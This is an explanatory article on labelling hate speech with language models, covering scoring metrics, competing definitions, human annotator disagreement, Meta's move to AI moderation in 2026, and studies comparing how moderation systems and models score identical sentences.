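# Labelling hate speech with language models: disagreement between models, prevalence estimates and audits

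## What hate-speech labels are used for and how they are scored

Hate speech is language that attacks or demeans people for a protected characteristic such as race, religion, sex or sexual orientation. Britain, Canada and France have laws against it. In the United States the First Amendment protects most of it, but the large social media platforms prohibit it in their own rules. Enforcing those rules, or studying how well they work, requires sorting posts into hateful and not hateful. The category that a person or program assigns to a post is a harm label. Human reviewers and small statistical models long did this sorting. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, now do a growing share of it for platforms and for the researchers and auditors who monitor them. Two such models can label the same post differently, so the choice of model can determine whether a post stays up or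 how much hate speech a study finds on a platform.

### Hateful, offensive or neither

Offensive language is rude, profane or insulting, whether or not it targets a protected group. "The referee is a blind idiot and should be sacked" is offensive but doesn't target anyone's religion or origin. "People of that religion are dirty and shouldn't teach our kids" contains no swear words, but it demeans people for their faith, and most definitions would count it as hate speech. "That religion is a plague on this town" is harder to classify. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* policy, which applies to Facebook, Instagram and Threads, covers direct attacks on people but not attacks on concepts or institutions, so a reviewer could leave the post up. A reader who takes it as an insult to the believers would call it hateful. Definitions differ on such cases, and people using the same definition also disagree about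 them.

Many researchers sort posts into hate speech, offensive but not hate speech, and neither, following *Automated Hate Speech Detection and the Problem of Offensive Language* (Davidson, Warmsley and colleagues, 2017). Earlier systems tended to treat any post containing a slur or a curse as hate speech. Davidson and colleagues started from a list of words and phrases that internet users had identified as hateful, compiled by the website Hatebase. They found 33,458 Twitter users who had written listed terms, collected those users' 85.4 million tweets, and drew about 25,000 at random from the ones that contained a listed term. At least three paid workers on the crowdsourcing site CrowdFlower then put each tweet into one of the three categories. The researchers told them to consider the context and not to treat any single word as proof of hate speech.

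A majority of workers agreed on a label for 24,802 tweets. They called 5% of them hateful, 76% offensive and 16.6% neither. Only 1.3% were called hateful by every worker who saw them. All the tweets contained a word from a hate-speech list, so a program that labelled every tweet containing such a word as hateful would have been wrong about nearly all of them.

The 5% figure covers only tweets that contain a listed word, by people who use listed words, so it is not the share of hate speech on Twitter. The collection excluded hateful tweets without any listed words. A conclusion about a whole platform needs a representative sample, in which each post's chance of selection is known. The labels also reflect the workers' habits. Davidson and colleagues found that the workers tended to treat racist and homophobic terms as hateful but sexist ones as merely offensive, and a model trained on such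 labels will learn the same distinction.

### What assigns the label

The oldest kind of automatic labeller still in wide use is a classifier trained on labelled posts. Davidson and colleagues built one with logistic regression, a standard statistical method. Their program turned each tweet into numbers describing its words and short phrases, grammar, sentiment and readability. It learned from the human labels how much weight to give each number, then assigned each tweet the category with the highest predicted probability. Later classifiers replaced the hand-made features with small language models such as Google's BERT, but they too need people to label thousands of examples first. The survey *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (Kath, Badhe and colleagues, 2026) describes these classifiers as weak on sarcasm, cultural context and coded phrases that only insiders recognise.

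A moderation endpoint is a ready-made service that takes a post and returns scores or flags for categories such as hate or harassment. It is easy to set up because the user doesn't have to write a prompt, but the provider has already decided what "hate" means. The user's main choice is the score above which a post counts as hateful.

An instruction-tuned model is a language model that has been trained further to follow written instructions. A user can ask it a yes-or-no question in ordinary words, such as "Is this post hate speech?", without supplying labelled examples. The answer depends on the wording of the question and on the model. Kath and colleagues report tests in which some older models flagged too little abuse, while others, including GPT-3.5 from 2022, flagged too much.

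The same kind of model can also apply a written policy. The user supplies the post and a rulebook with definitions, exceptions and examples, and the model judges the post against those rules. A platform that changes its rules can edit the rulebook instead of paying people to relabel thousands of posts. The model can also explain its decision, which helps a reviewer check it, though a wrong label can come with a fluent explanation.

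Platforms often combine these labellers. Running every post through a large model is often too slow and expensive, according to Kath and colleagues, so a small classifier may screen every post and pass only the doubtful ones to a large model. Human reviewers may see some of the remaining cases. The label that decides what happens to a post can therefore depend on several labellers in sequence, each of which makes its own errors.

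### Scoring a labeller on 1,000 posts

Researchers score a labeller by comparing its labels with reference labels, which are human labels they treat as correct. Suppose, in an invented example, that people read 1,000 posts and found 50 hateful, and that a model labelled the same posts.

| | Model flags the post | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful, by the reference labels | 40 | 10 | 50 |
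| Not hateful, by the reference labels | 38 | 912 | 950 |
| Total | 78 | 922 | 1,000 |

All the usual measures come from these cells.

| Measure | Meaning | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of all posts that is hateful | 50 / 1,000 | 5% |
| Recall | share of hateful posts that the model flags | 40 / 50 | 80% |
| Miss rate | one minus recall | 10 / 50 | 20% |
| False alarm rate | share of non-hateful posts that the model flags | 38 / 950 | 4% |
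| Precision | share of flagged posts that are truly hateful | 40 / 78 | 51% |
| Kappa | agreement after subtracting chance | (0.952 − 0.880) / (1 − 0.880) | 0.60 |

Raw agreement is a poor guide when one category is rare, so kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. The model and the people agree on 952 of the 1,000 posts, or 95.2%. But because most posts are harmless, two labellers who flagged posts at random, one 5% of the time and the other 7.8%, would still agree on about 88%. They would both flag 0.4% of the posts and both leave 87.6% unflagged. The model's agreement is 7.2 points above that level, out of a possible 12, which gives a kappa of 0.60. A model that never flagged anything would agree with the people on 95% of these posts, but its kappa would be zero.

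Precision and the false alarm rate are easy to confuse, and here they give very different impressions of the same 38 mistakes. The false alarm rate is only 4%, but it applies to 950 non-hateful posts, so there are nearly as many wrong flags as right ones and precision is only slightly above 50%.

The classifier that Davidson and colleagues trained shows the same effect in real data. Across all three categories its precision was 0.91 and its recall 0.90, but the large offensive category raised both figures considerably. For hate speech alone, recall was 0.61 and precision was 0.44, so more than half of its hate labels were wrong. It labelled only about 5% of the offensive tweets and 2% of the innocuous ones as hateful, but in every 1,000 tweets that was roughly 38 offensive and 3 innocuous tweets, compared with about 30 hateful ones that it labelled correctly.

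### Three uses, and the errors each can bear

People use hate-speech labels to decide what happens to individual posts, to estimate how much hate speech there is, and to judge whether a platform enforces its rules.

When a platform acts on single posts, each false alarm removes a post that the user was entitled to make, and each miss leaves an attack in view. The platform can trade one error for the other by changing the score at which it removes posts, and it can let users appeal. Precision is the share of removals that are correct. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) put it at more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, for all kinds of violation together, and said that less than 0.1% of everything people posted was wrongly removed. Both figures measure the same mistakes, the first as a share of removals and the second as a share of all posts. The first matters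 more to a user whose post has been removed, and it implies that about one removal in ten is an error.

An estimate of prevalence can be accurate despite many wrong labels if the errors cancel out. If the model in the table had raised 10 false alarms instead of 38, it would have flagged 50 posts, and the estimate would have been exactly right at 5%, even though a fifth of the flagged posts were harmless and a fifth of the hateful ones went unflagged. With 38 false alarms, a simple count of flags gives 7.8%, more than one and a half times the true figure. A very cautious model might flag only 20 posts, all of them hateful. It would be attractive for automatic removal because it flags no harmless posts, but its count would give an estimate of 2%. The rates of false alarms and missed posts, together with the true prevalence, determine how far the estimate is off.

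Meta's *Prevalence* defines the company's prevalence figure as the share of views, not of posts, that went to violating content, since a post may reach a million people or nobody. This is one reason counts of removals cannot substitute for it. The Online Hate Prevention Institute's *Is Meta underreporting hate speech?* points out that Facebook's removals of hate speech fell by 79% after Meta largely stopped removing it automatically in January 2025, while the prevalence figure hardly changed. The institute, an Australian campaign group, concludes that either users would never have seen the removed posts or the metric misses much of what they do see. Many of the earlier removals may also have been false alarms, and the two published series are not enough to determine which explanation is right.

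Judging a platform is the use that needs the most care, because an auditor's errors become findings about someone else. Suppose a platform has removed all 50 hateful posts and nothing else. If an auditor runs the model from the table on the remaining 950, the model flags 38 of them, and the audit wrongly reports that the platform left 38 hateful posts online. If the platform and the auditor use the same model, the audit instead misses hateful posts. The platform removes the 78 posts the model flags, the auditor finds nothing in the rest, and the 10 hateful posts still online go unreported.

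Another misleading sign of good enforcement is the proactive rate, the share of removed content that a platform's systems found before any user reported it. Meta's *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook* (2021) reports that this rate rose from 23.6% to over 97% for hate speech on Facebook. The rate leaves out posts that nobody removed, so it does not measure recall, and Meta cautioned that it does not show what the company is missing.

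### Meta's change of labeller in 2026

Meta is now moving much of this work from people to language models. In March Meta (2026) announced that over the next few years it would deploy more advanced AI systems for enforcement and rely less on outside vendors. People would still make the riskiest decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts. According to Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), the company compares a model's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before deployment. Meta reported that in early results the systems caught 5,000 scam attempts a day that no review team had caught, and found twice as much adult sexual solicitation with over 60% fewer mistakes. None of these results concerned hate speech, where the right answer is much harder to determine than it is for a fake login page.

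By June, language models had taken over half of human review requests, and Meta planned to raise that to nine in ten for certain content types by the end of the year, according to heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), which summarised a Financial Times report. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, left out the limit to certain content types. Meta had reportedly been using Google's Gemini and had told employees to switch to its own model, Muse Spark. Switching models can change which posts are removed even if the rules stay the same.

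Complaints followed in July, when *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the systems were deleting Facebook and Instagram accounts by mistake and that appeals often led only to more AI, which is hard to reconcile with the March assurance about appeals. On 25 November the Guardian published statements from Meta employees, which *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarised two days later. The employees said the AI misses nuance, particularly outside English, and takes down posts it should leave alone. They also said that some of the remaining teams had shrunk to two-thirds or half of their former size and that users found it harder to get mistakes corrected.

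Meta rejected the criticism and said that in its latest tests, the systems on average made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. Heise online had reported the same two figures in June.

Both sides could be right. Suppose that 90% of the human reviewers' mistakes were in widely spoken languages. If the new systems made 20% fewer mistakes in those languages but 50% more in all the others, the total would still fall by 13%. A relative improvement also doesn't show how accurate the new systems are. If human reviewers had produced the table above, 10% more violations found would mean 44 instead of 40, and 13% fewer false alarms would mean 33 instead of 38. Recall would rise to 88%, but more than two in five flags would still be wrong. To check the claim, outsiders would need the underlying error rates by language and type of violation, and posts to test the systems on.

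Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts the precision of its removals at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June, slightly better than the year before. But these figures are averages over all policy areas, and Meta itself decides which removals were correct.

Meta is also changing how it labels the samples used to estimate prevalence. In late 2025 the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes the rise to better training and new workflows for the reviewers who label the samples. It also announced that AI would help measure prevalence starting with the next reports. If the hate-speech figure changes after that, readers won't be able to tell from the percentage alone whether the cause is the posts or the new labelling.

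## Defining hate speech and choosing the human reference

Before scoring a model's labels, an evaluator has to decide what counts as hate speech and whose judgement settles doubtful cases. Alkiviadou notes that there is no universally accepted definition, possibly because countries understand free speech and harm differently. The right definition therefore depends on the purpose. A prosecutor has to apply the law and a moderator the platform's rules, while a researcher can write a codebook, a set of instructions for sorting texts into categories.

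### One post under three definitions

The invented post "You can't trust people of that religion with money" contains no slur, threat or call to action.

A post that only expresses a stereotype would probably not count as incitement to hatred under German criminal law. Section 130 of the criminal code broadly requires someone to stir up hatred, call for violence or attack human dignity in a way that could disturb the public peace. Insult and defamation fall under other sections, which have their own thresholds. *MUCnoHARM@GermEval Shared Task 2026* (2026), an entry in a German competition on detecting defamatory posts, notes that current systems only partly meet such legal requirements.

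YouTube's first Community Guidelines would have covered the post. They prohibited slurs and malicious stereotypes intended to attack or demean people for certain characteristics, according to The Future of Free Speech (2023), an organisation that promotes free expression. In mid-2008 YouTube dropped the reference to slurs and stereotypes but kept the ban on attacking or demeaning a group. A moderator could still remove the post under the new wording, but only after deciding that the stereotype demeans believers. A platform that prohibits only explicit dehumanisation would leave the post up.

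Davidson and colleagues defined hate speech for their workers as language that expresses hatred towards a group or is meant to derogate, humiliate or insult its members. A worker who followed this definition would probably call the post hateful. A study that used it could therefore count posts that broke neither the law nor the platform's rules, so its count would be a poor basis for accusing the platform of lax enforcement.

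Platforms have different hate speech rules, and each changes its rules over time. Karg's *Would it stay up?* lets readers test a statement against the written rules of nine platforms, in 29 versions from 2022 to 2026. If the verdict on the same statement changes between two versions, the change in the rule is probably the reason. The verdicts come from CoPE, a language model built to apply written policies, so they show how one model interprets the rules, not what the platforms removed.

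Some of those readings are doubtful. Snapchat's short rule prohibits demeaning, defamatory or discriminatory content based on characteristics such as religion or immigration status. Under several versions of the rule, CoPE would remove a statement criticising immigration policy, and under the 2022 version it would also remove one criticising a religion's teaching, with up to 79% confidence. Karg counts these verdicts as mistakes because the statements were written as examples that should stay up, but adds that the rule does little to help the model distinguish criticism of a policy from an attack on people.

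*A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 definitions from research, platforms, official bodies and chatbots into 14 elements. Almost all the definitions include a form of communication, a target, some harmful content and the characteristic for which the target is attacked. Without that last element, a definition describes offensive language in general. Other elements are optional, such as a list of protected characteristics, a mention of coded or ironic hate, and exceptions for attacks on someone's ideas or personality. If a codebook omits these exceptions, each labeller has to decide whether criticism of a religion counts as hate speech.

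### How far people disagree, and why

People who share a definition still disagree about how to apply it. The workers who labelled Davidson and colleagues' tweets were seldom unanimous in calling one hateful. *The Ghost Annotator* (Lai, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) describes another dataset, in which an average of five or six people rated each of 627 tweets for hate speech on a scale from 1 to 5. The raters all chose the same score for only 1.9% of the tweets, though a five-point scale leaves more room for small differences than a yes-or-no question.

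Some of this disagreement comes from differences between the labellers. Lai and colleagues cite research linking people's beliefs, identities and demographics to how toxic or offensive they find a message. For example, a member of a community that has reclaimed a slur may recognise it as a friendly greeting when an outsider sees only the slur. Other posts are ambiguous to everyone because they are sarcastic or the labeller can't see what they were replying to.

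The design of the labelling task also matters. For *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) recruited 917 people in the United States through the crowdsourcing site Prolific to label 3,000 tweets from Davidson and colleagues' collection. They gave everyone the same definitions and examples, and randomly assigned each person to one of five versions of the task, which differed only in the arrangement of the questions about hate speech and offensive language. Each tweet received three labels per question in each version.

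| Version | Arrangement of the questions | Labels "hate speech" | Labels "offensive" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Both on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| B | Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
| C | Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| D | All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| E | All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

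The share of hate speech labels was a quarter higher in version D than in version A, for the same tweets and the same definition. Version A needs the fewest clicks and produced the fewest hate speech and offensive language labels. Kern and colleagues suspect that it is the most common version in practice. In an earlier experiment they describe, people called 46.6% of tweets hateful when asked about hate speech first and 39.3% when asked about offensive language first.

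Labellers who saw different versions also disagreed about which tweets were hateful. When Kern and colleagues took each version's majority label for each tweet and compared the versions in pairs, agreement on hate speech was only 0.48 to 0.60 on a measure similar to kappa. The arrangement of the questions can't explain all of this disagreement, because each version had its own labellers, and two groups of three people would sometimes disagree even on identical screens. The differences in the overall percentages are better evidence of an effect, because labellers were randomly assigned to versions. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (Reiter, Kern and colleagues, 2026) found that language models' estimates for these tweets varied with the task design even more than people's did.

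### Human labelling as measurement

Survey researchers have long treated an answer as an imperfect measurement of something they cannot observe directly. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, apply this idea to labelling. In their basic model, the label that a person gives a text on one occasion is a sum:

label = true label + difficulty of the text + tendency of the person + noise of the occasion

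The three error terms produce different patterns. Even careful people get difficult texts wrong, often in the same way. A person who is stricter than another will consistently differ from them in the same direction. Someone who is tired or distracted may label the same text differently on two occasions. Adding more labellers per text will average out this noise and some of the personal tendencies, but it won't help with a text that nearly everyone gets wrong.

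This version of the model assumes that each text has one true label. Chew and colleagues also develop a version in which the true label can differ between people, which may suit hate speech better. This second version adds a source of variation they call relational alignment, which concerns the relationships among labellers. They also offer a test of which version fits a given set of labels. So far they have tried the approach on a different task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and found evidence of all the sources of variation. The test has not yet been applied to hate speech labels.

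Researchers who want to use the model have to plan for it, because several people must label each text and some of them must label the same text twice. Many published datasets contain only a majority label for each text, so researchers can't use them to separate the sources of error.

### Five kinds of reference label

Suppose ten people judge the post about religion and money. Four call it hateful, including all three who belong to the religion. The reference label then depends on how the researcher uses their answers.

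| Reference | Result for this post |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not hateful |
| Expert adjudication | Whatever a trained reviewer concludes from the written rule |
| Full distribution of votes | 40% hateful |
| Judgement of the targeted group | Hateful, by three votes to none |
| Scaling model | A severity score that allows for how strict each of the ten people is |

A majority vote is easy to obtain and gives each post a single label, which most scoring methods require. It works well where nearly everyone agrees, but on contested posts the result depends partly on which labellers are picked. If 60% of labellers would call a post hateful, three picked at random will produce a hateful majority 65% of the time, and two such groups will disagree 46% of the time. A model can then be marked wrong for disagreeing with a label that another three people would have reversed. *Aligning LLM Uncertainty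 with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (Lu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) also argues that models trained on majority labels become overconfident about contested posts.

Expert adjudication suits a law or a platform's rules, because training helps people judge what the text of a rule covers. But experts are expensive, and a small team can come to share an interpretation that others would reject. Sending experts only the posts on which several models disagree can save their time. In *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026), researchers used such disagreements to decide where to ask experts for advice, then had language models revise the codebook based on that advice. Models labelled more accurately with the revised codebook than with one that experts had spent months refining. However, this method misses posts that all the models get wrong in the same way.

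Keeping the full distribution of votes preserves the difference between a post that every labeller calls hateful and one that divides them, but it requires more labellers. For an evenly divided post, the standard error of the hateful share is 22 percentage points with five votes and 9 with 32. Removal is also a yes-or-no decision, so the user of the labels must eventually decide what to do with a post that 40% of labellers call hateful.

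One reason to use the targeted group's judgement of whether a post demeans them is that members know the history and usage of the words. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, used 300 posts containing one of three slurs, each labelled by at least five members of the community concerned. None of the eight language models and moderation systems they tested reliably agreed with the community's judgement. However, the labellers had to assume that the author of the post belonged to the community. A platform often doesn't know that, so a model could disagree with the labellers because it didn't make the same assumption. Members of a group also disagree with one another, so researchers still have to choose between the majority label and the distribution of labels.

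A scaling model estimates how severe each post is and how strict each labeller is at the same time. In the simplest form, the Rasch model from educational testing, the log-odds that a person calls a post hateful equal the post's severity minus that person's threshold. For a post with severity 0.5, someone with a threshold of −0.5 will say "hateful" 73% of the time and someone with a threshold of 1.5 will say it 27% of the time. The model corrects a post's severity estimate if the post happened to reach mostly lenient labellers.

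The Measuring Hate Speech corpus takes this approach. Lai and colleagues count 39,461 posts in it, each rated by about six people on several scales, including one for violence. The resulting score is useful for ranking posts by severity, but somebody still has to choose the score above which a post counts as hate speech. The simple model also assumes that people differ only in overall strictness. If one labeller is strict about insults to religion and another about insults to women, a single threshold per person describes neither well.

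### Whether models follow the definition in the prompt

Researchers can put the definition that human labellers used in a model's prompt, but the model may not apply it. A language model learns some notion of hate speech from its training, and *Codebook LLMs* (2024) warned that a model's labels may reflect such a general notion instead of the researcher's definition. Good accuracy doesn't rule this out, because the two usually lead to the same label.

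Giving a category the wrong definition on purpose can show whether a model follows the definition or relies on what it already knows about the label. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, swapped and altered definitions in several tasks and found that models used them inconsistently, often falling back on what they already knew. Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, swapped definitions in tasks with political texts, for example by giving the category "rally" the definition of another kind of protest. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2023, followed the swapped definitions in only 3% to 13% of cases, depending on the dataset. It kept the original label in 21% to 56% of cases and mostly chose a third category in the rest. Further training on human labels made two small models more accurate on the ordinary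 task, but it also made them more likely to stick to the original labels and hardly ever made them follow the definitions more closely.

This test is harsh, since few users would define a rally as something else, and a model that resists such an instruction may still respond to a sensible one. Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026) ran a test closer to ordinary use in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, with nine models, nearly all from 2024 or earlier, and five datasets of toxic or hateful posts. Adding each dataset's own definition to the prompt raised average accuracy only from 80.3% to 82.0%. Across all prompts with definitions or examples, the models corrected 34.8% of the errors they had made without them.

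The same models did respond when Casanova and colleagues gave them a definition from a different dataset. With narrow definitions, which require an attack on someone's identity, the share of posts they flagged was 7 to 12 percentage points too low. With broad ones, which include any disruptive behaviour, it was 9 to 13 points too high. So a definition can make a model stricter or more lenient without correcting most of its errors on particular posts. One borrowed definition even gave slightly better accuracy (82.6%) than the matching ones. This may mean that the people who labelled the data hadn't followed their own definition closely, in which case some of the models' apparent errors were labelling mistakes.

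Casanova and colleagues also suggest asking each candidate model, before labelling begins, to explain the concept in its own words, and comparing the answer with the definition. Models whose explanations were closer to the definition tended to be more accurate on the same dataset, with a correlation of 0.41. That correlation is too weak for the check to replace a test on labelled posts, but the check needs no labels.

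Barreto, Roesti and Tahaei (2026), in *Alignment Inertia*, looked at policies like those a platform might write. They first asked two small models from 2023 and 2024 to remove or allow 500 tweets without a policy. Then they added either a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation, or a strict one, which removes slurs and offensive content regardless of intent. Under the permissive policy, the models reversed 51% and 73% of their removals. Under the strict one, they reversed 48% and 58% of their decisions to allow a tweet.

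The researchers treat the remaining decisions as resistance to the policy, but this probably overstates how much the models resisted. They counted every tweet that a model had removed as a conflict with the permissive policy, and every tweet it had allowed as a conflict with the strict one. But under either policy, a model should remove dehumanising tweets and allow harmless ones, so some of the apparent resistance was correct labelling.

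Newer and larger models also have this problem. *Evaluating Criterion-Conditioned Behaviour of Large Language Models in Content Moderation* (Zhang, Peng and Loftin, 2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on harmful content in general. One criterion covered text whose author had a harmful intention, and another covered text that gave usable instructions for causing harm. A user's question about how to kill someone and get away with it meets the first criterion but not the second, yet Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, flagged it under both. When the two criteria required different labels, GPT-5.2 got both right in 17% to 53% of cases and Gemini in 7% to 47%, depending on the dataset.

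The reference labels in that experiment came from scores assigned by another model, GPT-4.1, so some of the failures may be due to errors in the reference. But on 200 examples, the majority of five human labellers agreed with the reference 82% to 98% of the time, depending on the criterion. That agreement is too high for reference errors alone to explain such low results.

A more detailed definition doesn't reliably help. Melis and colleagues tried definitions of increasing length on three small models from 2024 or earlier. On a set of artificial test posts, Llama 3 scored best with no definition, while Flan-T5 improved with every definition they gave it. When they told Mistral that some offensive content is not hate speech, its error rate fell from 35% to 23% on misleading but harmless posts, but rose from 21% to 29% on hateful posts with disguised spelling. Chance and Chang found that explicit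 definitions changed the reasons models gave more than their decisions.

A user can test a model with posts on which two definitions differ. People label each post under both definitions, and the model does the same. The model should change its label on the posts where the people changed theirs and keep its label on the others. An accuracy score under one definition can't show whether it does, and neither can a count of changed labels.

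### Whether a model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement

Lai and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of four small models from the probabilities they gave to each possible label. The models were more uncertain about a post the more the human labellers disagreed about it, which gives some support for sending uncertain posts to human reviewers and trusting the models on the rest. But when the models chose a label that no human had chosen, which is where a warning would be most useful, the two larger ones were more confident than the two smaller ones.

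Asking a model to state its confidence is easier, but a high score does not show that the label is right. Reiter and colleagues asked seven models, including GPT-5.4, for a confidence score with each label on the tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. The scores corresponded more closely to how often a model repeated its own label than to how often it agreed with people. Casanova and colleagues found that average stated confidence stayed between 85% and 91% whether the definition in the prompt was right or wrong. A high score suggests that the model would give the same label again, but it may still be applying the wrong definition.

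Lu and colleagues trained models to give a confidence that matches the split of human votes on sarcasm, sentiment and offensive language. If 60% of people call a post offensive and the model labels it offensive with 90% confidence, it is 30 points off and receives a smaller reward than it would for 60% confidence. After training, the models' confidence reflected human disagreement better, with no loss of accuracy. But the models learned the disagreements of particular labellers, and another population might disagree about different posts.

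### Telling a disputed definition from a mistake

Two reviewers disagree about the post on religion and money. If one thinks stereotypes count as hate speech and the other doesn't, they are using different definitions, and more careful reading won't resolve the disagreement. If both think stereotypes count but one overlooked the word "can't", that reviewer made a mistake. The labels are the same in both cases, so we need further evidence to tell whether the reviewers used different definitions or one of them misread the post.

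The simplest evidence comes from asking the same people to label the same posts again some weeks later, without showing them their first answers. Those who reverse labels at random were probably careless or unsure, while those who repeat their answers and label similar posts the same way are applying a different standard. It also helps to ask labellers which sentence of the codebook they relied on. If they cite different sentences, or read the same sentence differently, the codebook needs revising.

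Patterns in a model's errors can also reveal problems in the codebook. In *When F1 Is Not Enough* (2026), a model sorting political statements used the category "descriptive" too often. It found 82% of the statements that belonged there, but only 59% of those it put there were correct. The researchers reread the codebook and found conflicting guidance on statements about the future.

The most direct test is to rewrite the definition and repeat the labelling. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), three people and 13 language models sorted texts from a political science study, first with a standard codebook and then with one that had clearer definitions, explicit exclusions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. Several recent models reached a similar level of agreement with the people, while two small older ones got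 worse, perhaps because the longer instructions were too complex for them. Much of the original disagreement seems to have come from the codebook. Since the same people labelled the same texts twice, practice may also have raised their agreement. Having a second group repeat the task with the old codebook would show by how much.

The same test would help with the disputed Snapchat verdicts. If trained people who read the rule agree that criticism of immigration policy may stay up, the model made a mistake. If they disagree, the problem is the wording of the rule, and a different model might only hide it by consistently giving the same verdict.

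Even with the improved codebook, agreement was well below 1. When people understand a rule the same way and apply it consistently but still disagree about whether a post demeans someone, further checking won't produce a correct label. The researcher then has to choose whose judgement to use and report that choice with the results.

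## Choosing a model: how far models disagree, and in which direction

After choosing a definition and a set of reference labels, a researcher still needs to choose a model. Models differ in how often they are wrong and in which direction. One may miss most of the offensive posts in a sample, which would make a platform look less hateful than it is. Another may flag more than half of the harmless posts, which would make the platform look more hateful than it is.

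### Seven systems on the same sentences

Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems from 2024 or earlier. Two were moderation endpoints from OpenAI and Mistral. Four were instruction-tuned models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. The seventh was Google's widely used Perspective API, which returns a toxicity score.

The researchers built over 1.3 million English sentences from a template. Each sentence began with "all" or "some" and named one of 125 groups. Nearly a million contained a hostile phrase, such as "are criminals" or "don't fit in here", and most of these ended with a call to act against the group, sometimes an openly violent one. The rest were positive or neutral. The groups included religions, ethnic groups and sexual minorities, but also international students, Boomers, anti-vaxxers and members of the Ku Klux Klan.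 Some sentences named the group with a slur. Every group received the same hostile phrases, so any difference in how a system scored two groups came from the name.

On a scale from 0 to 1, the average score for the hostile sentences ranged from 0.514 for Perspective to 0.943 for Mistral's endpoint. GPT-4o averaged 0.569 and Mistral Large 0.797, and the other three systems were in between.

The systems' scores mean different things, so these averages don't show how many sentences each system would remove. An endpoint's score expresses confidence that a text is prohibited. The instruction-tuned models rated severity from 1 to 10, and a model can classify a sentence as hate speech with complete confidence and still rate it only 6. Perspective scores toxicity, which is broader than hate speech.

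The systems also differed in how much their scores varied. The middle half of the scores spanned 0.014 for Mistral's endpoint and 0.747 for OpenAI's. Fasching and Lelkes read a wide range as inconsistency, but it may also mean that a system distinguishes between more and less severe sentences. Some of the sentences call for a group to be exterminated and others say only that it is too sensitive, so a labeller that gives both nearly the same score is consistent but not very useful for telling them apart.

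Comparing two groups within one system avoids the problem of different scales. Fasching and Lelkes give these averages for identical hostile phrases about "woke people" and about Christians:

| System | "Woke people" | Christians | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral endpoint | 0.943 | 0.970 | 0.027 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.646 | 0.711 | 0.065 |
| Perspective API | 0.508 | 0.588 | 0.080 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.538 | 0.642 | 0.104 |
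| GPT-4o | 0.464 | 0.588 | 0.124 |
| OpenAI endpoint | 0.417 | 0.814 | 0.397 |

All six gave higher scores when the target was Christians, but the OpenAI endpoint's score nearly doubled while Mistral's barely changed. Most definitions of hate speech protect religion, but many don't protect political views, so OpenAI's endpoint may be applying a narrower concept of hate speech rather than neglecting a group.

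The averages across all seven systems fit this reading. They were highest for sentences about sexual orientation (0.822) and race (0.786), and lowest for those about education (0.557) and interest groups such as animal rights activists (0.500), where scores also varied most. The prompt for the instruction-tuned models didn't define hate speech, so it was unclear whether abuse of high school dropouts should count, which probably explains some of the disagreement. But the systems also diverged on groups that any definition would cover. Hostile sentences about Asians averaged 0.999 on Mistral's endpoint and 0.627 on Perspective.

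Six of the systems gave a yes-or-no verdict as well as a score, so Fasching and Lelkes could estimate the score at which each began to flag sentences. The endpoints used the same threshold for every group, about 0.40 at OpenAI and 0.629 at Mistral. The instruction-tuned models' thresholds varied by group. Mistral Large began flagging at around 0.4 for Christians, 0.5 for Asians and above 0.6 for anti-Black slurs, although the last figure is uncertain because the model often refused to rate sentences with slurs. Claude and GPT-4o had thresholds near zero for the worst slurs, so they flagged almost every sentence containing one, whatever its score.

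A user who collects only ratings and applies one cut-off to them all will therefore get different decisions from those the model would have made. A single cut-off also does not guarantee equal treatment, because the scores themselves may depend on the group.

The systems disagreed most about positive sentences containing slurs, such as "All [slur] are great people." With anti-Black slurs, Claude's average scores ranged from 0.855 to 0.998, and the OpenAI endpoint's from 0.018 to 0.142. Claude apparently treated the word as harmful in itself, while the endpoint scored the sentence by its friendly meaning. Either label can be right, depending on the platform's rules. A platform that bans slurs outright would want Claude's, while one that permits reclaimed slurs might prefer the endpoint's.

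Positive sentences without slurs were less of a problem. Most systems gave them average scores below 0.02, but Mistral's endpoint and Perspective averaged around 0.1. Mistral's endpoint scored praise of white nationalists and Klan members above 0.99, while OpenAI's scored it at 0.03 or less. Fasching and Lelkes count such high scores as false positives, though a platform that prohibits praise of hate groups would want those posts flagged. Mistral's endpoint also gave praise of blind people an average score above 0.1, which is harder to defend.

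The experiment shows that the systems disagree, but it can't show which is right, because no people labelled the sentences. The template also produces sentences like "Some Boomers are too sensitive", which the dataset counts as hate speech but few readers would. Real posts contain sarcasm, coded language and replies to other posts, which the template leaves out.

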